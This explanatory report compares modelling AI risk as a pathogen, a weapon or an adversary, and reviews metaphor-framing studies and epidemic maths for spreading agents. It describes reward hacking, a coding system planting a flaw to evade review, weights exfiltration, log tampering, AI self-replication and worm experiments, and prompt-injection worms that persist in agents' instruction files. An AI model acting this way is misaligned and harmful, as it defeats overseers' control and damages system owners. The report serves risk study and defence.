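# Modeling AI Risk as a Pathogen, a Weapon or an Adversary

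## What a threat model does, and three ways to model AI risk

A threat model is a structured account of what could cause harm, by what route, and which defenses would stop it. Engineers write one before they spend money on protection, because a precaution against one danger may do nothing about another. People who plan defenses against harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed much of their thinking from older fields. Models based on epidemiology, the study of how disease moves through populations, treat AI as something that spreads. Those based on arms control treat it as an instrument that people misuse, and those based on computer security treat it as an opponent that adapts. Planners who start from different models measure different things and tend to choose different defenses.

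Whatever field it comes from, a threat model must include a cause, a route from that cause to harm, a quantity that someone can estimate, and a ranking of defenses. Take, for example, a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy.

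The cause in their threat model is a human attacker, anyone from a hobbyist to a state, with help from an AI model. The route depends on one hard step, writing an "elite exploit". This is attack code that works against software on more than ten million systems, needs no click from the victim, and gives the attacker at least administrator-level control remotely. The quantity is economic damage, which they estimate would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such exploits. They are less sure about defenses. They argue that AI companies should test their models for this ability and consider safeguards if it appears, but the experts they surveyed disagreed about which policies would reduce the risk most.

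Even a complete threat model doesn't determine how much risk is too much. Halstead and Righetti point out that California's AI law SB 53 uses a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could do more than $100 billion of damage. Modeling can't resolve a hundredfold difference like this, so whoever commissions the model has to set the threshold.

### Two senses of the term

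Security engineers used the phrase "threat model" long before AI researchers did, and they mean something narrower by it. They start from a target, such as a database or a company network, and describe who might attack it, along which paths, and what defenses they would face. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as risk assessment that covers "the attack and defense sides" of a system or a piece of data. Halstead and Righetti instead start from a capability and ask how it could lead to harm, and how large or likely that harm would be.

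The two senses overlap. Some security methods also rate the likelihood and consequences of each threat, and engineers can use the ratings to decide which defenses to prioritize, according to *Tactical Threat* (2017), a guide from the software industry association SAFECode. Still, a reader who expects a damage estimate and receives a diagram of attack paths, or the reverse, will think half the work is missing.

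Other people avoid the phrase. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already had a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The chapter's commitments are for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), and according to the European Commission they are relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Chin (2025) raises a more serious objection in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*: the word "threat" implies somebody who threatens, and some AI risks have no such actor.

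Chin's point is a good one, and it matters for the comparison with disease because a virus has no plan. If "threat model" covered only attackers, the definition would rule out that comparison before anyone had looked at the evidence for it. The broad sense avoids this, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. Its definition of threat modelling covers ways in which an AI system could be open to exploitation or misuse "or otherwise cause harm".

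### Agents, open weights, misuse and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps using software tools. It might create files, act on websites or hand part of the job to other agents. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent adapts as it goes and works with little or no human oversight. An agent with the right permissions can run commands itself, while a chatbot that only returns text usually needs a person to act on its answer for it to have any effect in the world.

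A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can watch how customers use the model, turn some of them away or withdraw the model altogether. It loses these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also note that people with access to the weights can often strip out safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on data of their own. (AGI is artificial general intelligence; the paper sets out the safety strategy of the AI company Google DeepMind.)

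Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the use goes against the developer's intent, which excludes cases where the developer intends the harm or a government builds a model to cause it. Bengio and colleagues, who write of "malicious use", set no such condition. This difference matters in practice because the developer controls most of the safeguards against misuse, and those safeguards offer little protection when the developer intends the harm.

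Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or instructed it. Shah and colleagues use the word only where the system causes harm "knowingly", by which they mean that the reason for the harm lies inside the system or its training and is one that the designers would not endorse. This definition mostly avoids claims about machine minds. In principle, researchers could find such a reason by examining the model's internal activity, even if the model could not put it into words.

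Two of their examples illustrate the difference between a mistake and misalignment. In the first, an assistant jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. This is a mistake, because nobody had told the assistant about the funeral. In the second, developers reward a coding system for how many of its changes go into use. It learns to cut corners where human reviewers are unlikely to look, and later plants a flaw that lets it put code into use without any review. This is misalignment, and it arose from an ordinary reward that measured slightly the wrong thing.

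### The pathogen, weapon and adversary models

The pathogen model treats AI systems, or instructions that pass between them, as something that copies itself and spreads. The weapon model treats AI as a tool that people use to cause harm deliberately. The adversary model treats the AI system itself as an opponent that takes the defenses into account when choosing its actions.

| | Pathogen model | Weapon model | Adversary model |
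|---|---|---|---|
| What planners count | Running copies, or machines and agents that carry the harmful code or instructions | People willing to do harm, and the models and chips within their reach | Harmful actions open to the AI system, and how many of them would go unnoticed |
| Who has to intend the harm | Nobody | A human | The AI system, in the sense that it acts on reasons its developers would reject |
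| Does the source of harm react to defenses? | Not by planning; variants that slip past a defense survive and multiply | The human does, the instrument does not | Yes, and it may anticipate them |
| Main quantity | Reproduction number (R): the average number of new infections or copies that one causes before its removal | Uplift: how much access to the AI raises a person's chance of success, compared with the tools they already had | The chance that a harmful attempt succeeds before anyone stops it |
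| First defense that comes to mind | Isolate the affected machines and remove copies quickly | Keep dangerous capabilities away from dangerous people | Limit the system's permissions and watch what it does |

Epidemiologists worked out the mathematics of spreading infections in the early twentieth century. Decades later, computer scientists borrowed the vocabulary to name programs that copied themselves, and the comparison proved apt. Between 1998 and 2005, according to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. The comparison extends to AI through self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The EU code lists the ability to self-replicate among the possible sources of risk that developers have to consider.

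In the GovAI study, Halstead and Righetti considered only worms that cannot act as agents and rewrite their own code after release. A worm that could do so would still spread like a disease, but it would also respond to the people trying to stop it. The pathogen model leaves out that response because it covers only spread.

Arms control grew out of efforts to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons through treaties, inspections and export controls. It reached AI through dual-use technology, meaning technology with both harmless and harmful uses. A model that is good at biology can help with medical research and also help someone make a weapon. Chin classes this kind of catastrophe as intentional and human-caused, with a direct path from a capable model to mass injury. The natural way to measure this risk is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with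 and without the AI, usually against a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

Security engineers have always assumed an opponent who studies the defense and looks for a way around it. Until recently, that opponent was a person, and an AI system was one more thing to protect from intruders. Planners now treat the AI system itself as a possible opponent. Shah and colleagues recommend treating it as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who holds a valid badge and may be working against the firm. The EU code's definition of insider threats also lists AI models alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

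### Why it matters who has the bad intent

Shah and colleagues sort AI risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. In misuse, the user is the adversary, and in misalignment, the AI system is. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

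Their reason is practical, since defenses against a bad human differ greatly from defenses against a bad AI system. To stop a malicious user, they would test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, they would train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict access to vetted users, monitor for abuse and guard the weights against theft. To stop a misaligned system, they propose that developers first try to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals, using AI to help humans supervise work that is too hard or too fast for them to check alone. Developers would then assume that the training may have failed and limit the damage through access controls and monitoring.

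Monitoring and access restrictions appear on both lists, but the two threats differ in whether defenders can rely on the model. The model can help defend against a malicious user by refusing requests. If the model itself is misaligned, defenders can't count on its cooperation, and a second copy of it may not be a reliable guard. The EU code makes the same distinction among insider threats to a company's unreleased weights. It prescribes background checks for people and sandboxes, meaning sealed-off computing environments, for AI models.

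Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. A planner who takes that label literally will think of testing, the standard remedy for things that break. Shah and colleagues agree that testing works well when there is no adversary. It works less well on a system that behaves differently under test, and Bengio and colleagues themselves report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. For loss of control, the adversary label therefore seems the safer guide for planning, whatever one thinks about machine intent.

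Real cases also mix the categories. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights, and they advise combining the defenses from both areas for such cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly divides risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, and warns that misuse can lead to misalignment.

Combining defenses can involve tradeoffs, though. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what people want is also more useful to people who want something terrible. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and they emphasize good governance and controls that work from outside the model.

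The pathogen model describes how harm spreads, whatever the motive, so it does not fit in a scheme based on intent. It applies to a criminal's worm, which is misuse; to an AI system that copies itself to escape its developer, which is misaligned; and to a corrupted instruction that passes from agent to agent without anyone intending it. A planner can therefore use the pathogen model together with either of the other two.

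### A break-in at a company

Suppose an AI agent gets into a company's computers overnight with a stolen password and starts reading files. The security team finds it in the morning.

Someone using the pathogen model will first ask where else the agent has spread, either by copying itself or by leaving instructions that other agents will read and follow. The team can find the answer in the network records and start disconnecting machines before it knows who is behind the attack.

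With the weapon model, the first questions are who sent the agent and whether that person could have broken in without it. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company may be able to trace the customer and close the account, but with an open-weight model there may be no account to close. If the attacker could have done the same with ordinary hacking tools, tighter limits on AI models would not have prevented much.

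A planner who uses the adversary model will want to know whether anyone told the agent to do this, and how it will react when it notices that the team has found it. The evidence is the agent's instructions and the record of its steps, though the agent may have tampered with that record. The team should also withdraw all of the agent's permissions at once, because removing them one at a time gives the agent a chance to find other access.

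## Whether the comparison chosen changes the defense people recommend

The three planners in the break-in example saw the same evidence and asked different questions. Much of the difference comes from each model's assumptions about the source of harm. Some of it could come from the words alone, since "virus" suggests quarantine and "enemy" suggests fighting. Psychologists have tested the influence of such words mostly on the subject of crime, not AI, and the effect has looked smaller in later studies than in early ones.

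### Crime as a virus or a beast

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighborhood, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighborhood. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

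Two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. They counted more police or harsher penalties as enforcement, and better schools or a stronger economy as social reform. Among students who read about a beast, 74% recommended enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

The researchers then changed only one word in the report, so that it opened by calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus". Among 253 American adults recruited online, 71% of those who read "beast" favored enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Many people had simply asked for more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention. When the researchers reclassified those answers by what each person thought police officers were for, the shares favoring enforcement fell to 59% and 37%.

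Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. Most participants said the crime figures were the part of the report that mattered most to them. Only 3% of the students and 7% of the online group picked the metaphor, and the result was the same without them. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found the effect even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. A planner who reviews their own reasons is therefore unlikely to discover that a comparison swayed them.

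Two further experiments are relevant to how teams investigate. In one, participants chose whether to look into education, the economy, the police or the prisons before making a recommendation. Of those who had read the beast metaphor, 40% chose police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read the virus metaphor. In the other, the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, and it made no significant difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people take in the facts that follow.

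### Attempts to repeat the result

These experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" pushed people toward enforcement or "virus" pushed them away from it. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a version that called crime a "problem". In two of its four experiments, participants also ranked five policies before and after reading.

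Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. The first three had about 250 participants each, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but probably not a small one, so they ran the fourth with 1,026 people. Reading about crime did change opinions, whatever the wording. Each person was scored from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two policies were enforcement, and after reading, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. A briefing on an AI incident might similarly shift opinion toward enforcement, whether or not it mentions viruses or enemies.

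Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one of the five policies, "neighborhood watch" programs, had hidden the effect. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. Earlier raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but by 2014 new raters put it at 37. In 876 answers, 350 of them from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, "virus" readers chose enforcement more often than "beast" readers if neighborhood watch counts as enforcement, but less often if it counts as reform.

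A finding is weak evidence if it reverses when one option is relabeled. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a better test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and education reform. Of those who read "beast", 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who read "virus". In 2011 they had reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than party affiliation. This time 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

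| Experiment | Answers compared | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several vivid phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment, first choices | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, pooled answers, neighborhood watch as enforcement | 876 | 54% | 61% |
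| The same answers, neighborhood watch as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies only | 521 | 61% | 53% |

A German version of the experiment was inconclusive. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people and found the original pattern only when they excluded answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they included those answers, as the 2011 study had, the difference was not statistically significant.

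*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with a total of 34,783 participants. It included only studies that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical version, which excluded the 2011 paper. On average, metaphors moved opinion by 0.11 standard deviations, which would switch about 4 people in 100 to the other side in an evenly split audience. Metaphorical words had an effect of only 0.04, which would switch fewer than 2 in 100.

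Metaphorical concepts had a larger effect, 0.22, or about 9 people in 100. Brugman and colleagues define a concept as an idea that organizes a whole message, with or without figurative words. For example, news coverage that concentrates on who is ahead treats an election as a race. But such coverage also reports different facts from coverage of the candidates' policies, so the facts may explain some of the larger effect.

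The remaining evidence suggests that changing one word moves opinion by between zero and about eight percentage points, enough to tip a close vote but not to explain why planners arrive at entirely different defenses. The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task. The evidence on professionals is little more than anecdote. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite a case in which police kept information about a serial rapist secret to trap him, when sharing it could have prevented some of the attacks. The criminologist who described the case attributed the secrecy to the officers seeing themselves as hunters, though police can have other reasons for secrecy.

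### Comparisons for AI

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 things people compare AI to, including a brain, a weapon, an agent, a tool for malicious actors and a source of pollution. Pathogens are not on the list; the nearest entry is probably "organism".

Maas argues that comparisons influence five stages of policymaking. They affect which inventions attract support, which disciplines study the effects, which problems reach the agenda, which remedies officials consider, and how legislators and judges treat the technology. For example, officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development. In a copyright dispute over AI image generators, the artists' side called the models collage tools. Their critics compared a model to an inspector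 who measures artworks, which would suggest that no copying had occurred.

These are case histories, so it is hard to know what would have happened under another name. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* recounts Maas's claim that the word "cyberspace" helped the US military justify its role in cybersecurity by making the internet sound like a domain of conflict alongside land and sea. The word may have helped, but the military had networks to defend whatever they were called. Of the five stages, the choice of disciplines is where the comparison most plausibly affects threat modeling. An organization that thinks of AI as a disease may hire epidemiologists, who will measure what they know how to measure, and a five-minute survey would not detect that effect.

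For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and grouped them under 20 common metaphors, such as a tool, a friend or a thief. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less and be less willing to use it. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like the answers made AI sound, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. The study can't show whether the metaphors affect trust or whether people choose metaphors that fit the trust they already have.

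Experiments can separate cause from effect, and several have varied how people hear about AI:

- *Hopes and fears.* In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a national US survey, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, made no difference by themselves.
- *Environmental effects.* Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found in a sample of 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation.
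- *Kinds of harm.* *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and risks to human existence the least.
- *Human-like language.* *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares people's views before and after they read about AI in either human-like or plain terms. Another group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks.

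None of these studies answers the planner's question. Most of them change the subject or the facts along with the wording, and they measure attitudes to AI more than views on particular defenses. Stone (2026) complains more generally in *Narrative Frames* that researchers define "frames" too inconsistently for anyone to compare their studies.

No one seems to have tested experimentally whether people choose different defenses when the same AI risk, with the same facts, is described as a pathogen, a weapon or an adversary. Such an experiment would be difficult to run with security planners, because few organizations could recruit enough of them. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 participants to have a good chance of detecting a small effect across three wordings.

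Until somebody does, the crime studies are the nearest evidence, and it isn't clear whether metaphors would have a larger or smaller effect for AI. Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors may matter more when people need them to understand a subject, which would mean a larger effect for AI than for crime. But Brugman and colleagues found that metaphorical concepts had about half as much effect on science and education topics as on others.

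### A persuasive comparison and a working model

Maas holds that a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for a figure of speech, but a threat model contains claims about the world that evidence can contradict. Its recommendation follows from stated assumptions and would still follow if somebody replaced "virus" with a neutral label.

Suppose malicious instructions are spreading among a company's AI agents, and each affected agent passes them to 1.5 others on average before the security team removes it. At that rate, 100 new cases lead to 150 more, then 225. If agents pass the instructions on at a steady rate, removing each affected agent in half the time cuts the average to 0.75. The same 100 cases then lead to 75 more, then 56, and the outbreak ends after about 400 cases in total. A planner would recommend faster removal even if nobody had compared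 the instructions to a disease.

Now suppose an attacker notices the faster removals and rewrites the instructions so that they spread twice as quickly. The reproduction number goes back to 1.5, and faster removal no longer ends the outbreak. It might be better to close the channel through which the agents share messages. The recommendation changes because the rate of spread is now assumed to respond to the defense. The company can check this assumption in its own records by comparing the rate before and after it sped up removal.

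Wording can still affect a working model by influencing what people investigate, as it did when readers of the "beast" report asked about police and prisons. A team that starts from disease may collect good data on transmission but never ask who wrote the instructions, so its advice would be incomplete even if its calculations were correct. One precaution is to describe the incident in plain words, and list the evidence to collect, before anyone proposes a comparison. Support for this is thin, since it rests mainly on the one crime experiment in which the metaphor came last, but the precaution takes little effort.

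### Taking the comparison out

Before acting on a recommendation, a planner can rewrite it without the comparison and check whether the reasons still hold. "Quarantine these agents, because the instructions spread like a virus" might become "Disconnect the agents that use this shared folder, because the logs show that others copied instructions from it." Colleagues can check the logs even if they dislike the medical language.

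Other recommendations are harder to justify without the comparison. One is "AI is like a nuclear weapon, so governments should control it by treaty." Without the comparison, the planner has to say what the treaty would limit and how inspectors would count it, which is harder for software than for warheads. Another is "The agent is an enemy, so withdraw all its access at once." This needs either some evidence that the agent looks for new access when it loses the old, or an argument that the precaution is justified without such evidence.

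The rewriting tests only the reasons already written down. Maas's advice in The Regulatory Review to ask what the comparison hides and try a different one is more useful for finding missing reasons. A planner who started by comparing AI risk to disease would then ask who gains from the spread and whether anyone is adjusting to the defenses.

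## Estimating how far AI agents or malicious instructions could spread

Before deciding how many machines to disconnect, a security team needs to estimate how far an AI agent or malicious instruction will spread if the team does nothing. Epidemiologists make such estimates by dividing a population into groups and calculating how fast its members move from one group to the next. The same method works for computers and AI agents once the team has defined what is spreading and what counts as a case.

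### Building the model

A susceptible host can catch the infection, an infected host has it and can pass it on, and a recovered host has lost it and can't catch it again. A computer has recovered if a security team wipes it and closes the gap that let the attacker in, but it is susceptible again if the team only wipes it. Epidemiologists call the model of the first case SIR and the model of the second SIS, after the order in which a host moves through the groups.

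The model needs two rates. The transmission rate, β, is the number of new infections that one infected host causes per day while all the others are still susceptible. It equals the number of contacts per day times the chance that a contact passes the infection on. The recovery rate, γ, is the share of infected hosts that recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. In a population of N hosts, of which S are susceptible and I are infected:

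change in infected hosts per day = β × I × S/N − γ × I

The equation includes the fraction S/N because contact with an already infected host causes no new infection. At the start, S/N is close to 1, so the number of infected hosts grows if β is larger than γ. The reproduction number R is β/γ, which is the number of infections a host causes per day times the average number of days it stays infected, so the threshold for growth is R = 1.

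If an infected agent passes on malicious instructions 0.3 times a day and keeps them for five days, R is 1.5. If cleaned agents can be infected again, the infection settles at the level where new cases balance recoveries. At that level, the susceptible share of agents, S/N, is 1/R and the infected share is 1 − 1/R, or one third in this example. If cleaned agents are immune, the outbreak ends after infecting a total share z of the population, where z = 1 − e^(−Rz). That share is 58% for an R of 1.5 and 80% for an R of 2. Both results assume that every agent is equally likely to meet every other.

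To work out how much time they have, planners need the generation time as well as R. The generation time is the average gap between a host's infection and the infections it causes. With an R of 2, the number of new cases doubles every generation and passes 1,000 after ten generations. That takes ten hours if a generation lasts an hour, and a month if it lasts three days.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly hosts spread the infection, which epidemiologists measure with a dispersion parameter, k. A value below 1 means that most hosts infect nobody and a few infect many, a pattern familiar from COVID-19 as superspreading. A very large value means that hosts differ no more than they would by chance.

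R also depends on how unevenly contacts are spread across the network. Suppose 90 agents have two contacts each and ten hubs have 20 each, with the links made at random, and an infected agent has a 20% chance of passing its instructions to any given contact. More than half of all links lead to a hub, so the instructions soon reach one. An agent at the end of a random link has on average 10.5 contacts besides the one that infected it, which makes R about 2.1. Using the average of 3.8 contacts per agent would instead give an R of 0.76 and suggest a short outbreak.

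### A whole model or a piece of text

An AI agent can copy an entire model to another machine, including the weights, the software that runs them and the prompt that sets the task. The copy is exact and can run without the original machine. But larger models need a server with expensive graphics chips (GPUs), and the files can exceed 100 gigabytes.

A malicious instruction is much smaller than an AI agent because it uses the victim's model and computing power. It can be a few paragraphs in a message or a shared document, and it spreads when an agent reads it, saves it and later writes it into something that another agent reads. But agents summarize and rephrase what they read, so the text can lose the part that makes it spread.

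Estimating how far copied models could spread means counting the susceptible hosts, which are machines that an agent can break into and that have enough memory. For malicious instructions, the hosts to count are agents that read and remember other people's text.

### Models that copy themselves

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. An agent had to break into a server, copy a whole model onto it and start the model. The attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

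| Model | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
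| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models are open-weight and copied themselves. Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so they copied the largest Qwen model, and their rows measure skill at the task more than self-replication. The column without refusals is the better estimate for an attacker who rewords a request until the model complies. The rates also go out of date quickly. Claude's rate rose from 6% for the May 2025 version to 81% for the February 2026 version, and the study appeared in May 2026.

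The researchers then let copies of the largest Qwen model attack further servers. Excluding refusals, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Every copy had the same weights but the targets differed between hops, so the decline doesn't mean that the model weakened as it spread, as an infection might. The later copies were better at breaking in, gaining full control of the server in 94% of attempts at the second hop and 96% at the third, compared with 64% at the first. They failed more often at moving and starting the model.

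If each copy gets one attempt, the whole chain succeeds about 0.1% of the time (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). If each copy gets ten attempts, all ten fail at the first hop 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰), so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. The same calculation gives 61% for the second hop and 46% for the third. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of completing the chain.

The jump from 0.1% to 25% depends on the attempts being independent. Ten attempts can all fail for the same reason, for example because the server's disk is too small, or because the first attempt sets off an alarm and somebody blocks the rest. In the extreme case, where every attempt on a given server has the same outcome, ten attempts are no better than one and the chance of completing the chain stays at 0.1%. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of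 room in their working context, which a second attempt might well overcome. If refusals count as failures, ten attempts per hop would complete the chain only about 4% of the time, and a model that refuses a prompt once may refuse it on all ten attempts.

The same rates suggest how many attempts a copy would need for R to reach 1, which means succeeding once, on average, before somebody removes it. At a 19% success rate, that takes between five and six attempts on new targets, and at 6% about 17. We don't know whether a copy would find that many targets, because the researchers gave the agent each server's address. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs.

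Their servers were also easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and stored login details where an intruder could find them. None had a web firewall, limits on repeated requests, intrusion detection or the monitoring software that companies install on their machines. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help. One completed chain proves that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it would.

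In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

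The worm did far better than Palisade's agents, and the software around the model is a likely reason. The software gave the model technical information that small models lack, recorded what had failed and let the worm revise its approach. Varied attempts over a week are closer to independent than ten repeats of the same attempt.

A useful estimate of R counts only the hosts infected early, while most of the others are still susceptible. Dividing all the new infections by all the infected hosts gives 20.4 divided by 21.4 (counting the host where the worm started), or 0.95, as if the worm had been dying out from the beginning. Every finished outbreak that starts from one host gives a number just under 1 by this method, because each infected host except the first has exactly one source.

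Only machines with a GPU could run the worm's AI model, and smaller devices sent their queries to one of those machines. A planner therefore needs to count hosts that can run the AI model separately from hosts that only extend the worm's reach. Patched machines can also return to the epidemic model's susceptible group, because the worm read public security notices and exploited three flaws disclosed after its AI model's training had ended. Older worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya carried a fixed list of flaws, so a patch took a machine out of danger.

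The 62% comes from a network where the researchers had planted common weaknesses in every machine. They also left out any means of hiding, so a defender watching the network would have had an easier job than against a criminal's version. For further work on defense, they discuss better detection, automatic patching and stricter separation between machines.

AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without powerful servers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic with cheap household electronics. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, and others stronger than it completed the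 whole process in simplified tests, which left out some security steps, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

*Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests that included running a lightweight model across 15 TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. If a working copy needs all 15 boxes, the group is the host, and 15 hijacked boxes count as one infection.

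Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about ten in ten days. Ten days is also the median time companies took to detect an intrusion in a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so with plenty of targets and no failures they could reach ten copies in a few hours. Slower spread leaves more time to react, but people rarely monitor household devices.

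### Instructions that pass between agents

In *AgentWorm*, first posted in March 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent takes part in group chats, installs add-ons and loads a file of standing instructions whenever it starts. The worm is a text that persuades the agent to save it in that file. A trial succeeded if the agent saved the text, carried out the command in it after a restart and passed the text on.

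Over 2,250 trials with five AI models, the success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. In chains of up to five hops, the text survived an average of 4.8 hops when agents recommended an infected add-on and 4.1 when they shared a link, since both routes delivered the same text every time. When agents had to write the text out themselves, the wording grew vaguer and the average fell to 3.0.

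These trials also test the independence assumption, because the worm could try a target up to three times. With GLM-5, the first try succeeded 48% of the time. Three independent tries would have raised that to 86%, but the actual rate was 56%. With Kimi-K2.5, the rate rose from 22% to 40%, while independence predicts 53%. If repeated attacks on servers are as correlated as these were, the combined chance of success for Palisade's ten attempts would be well below 25%.

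Zhang and colleagues estimate spread by multiplying the number of agents that each infected agent meets per cycle by the share of those meetings that pass on the infection. They assume five meetings per cycle, so for Kimi-K2.5, with a success rate of 0.40, each infected agent infects 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per cycle. Their graphs label this number R, but R counts all the infections that an agent causes until somebody cleans it. If operators clean half of the infected agents at the end of each cycle, an infected agent lasts two cycles on average and infects four others, so R is 4. Cleaned agents can be infected again, so the SIS formula applies, and the share of agents infected at equilibrium is 1 − 1/4, or about 75%.

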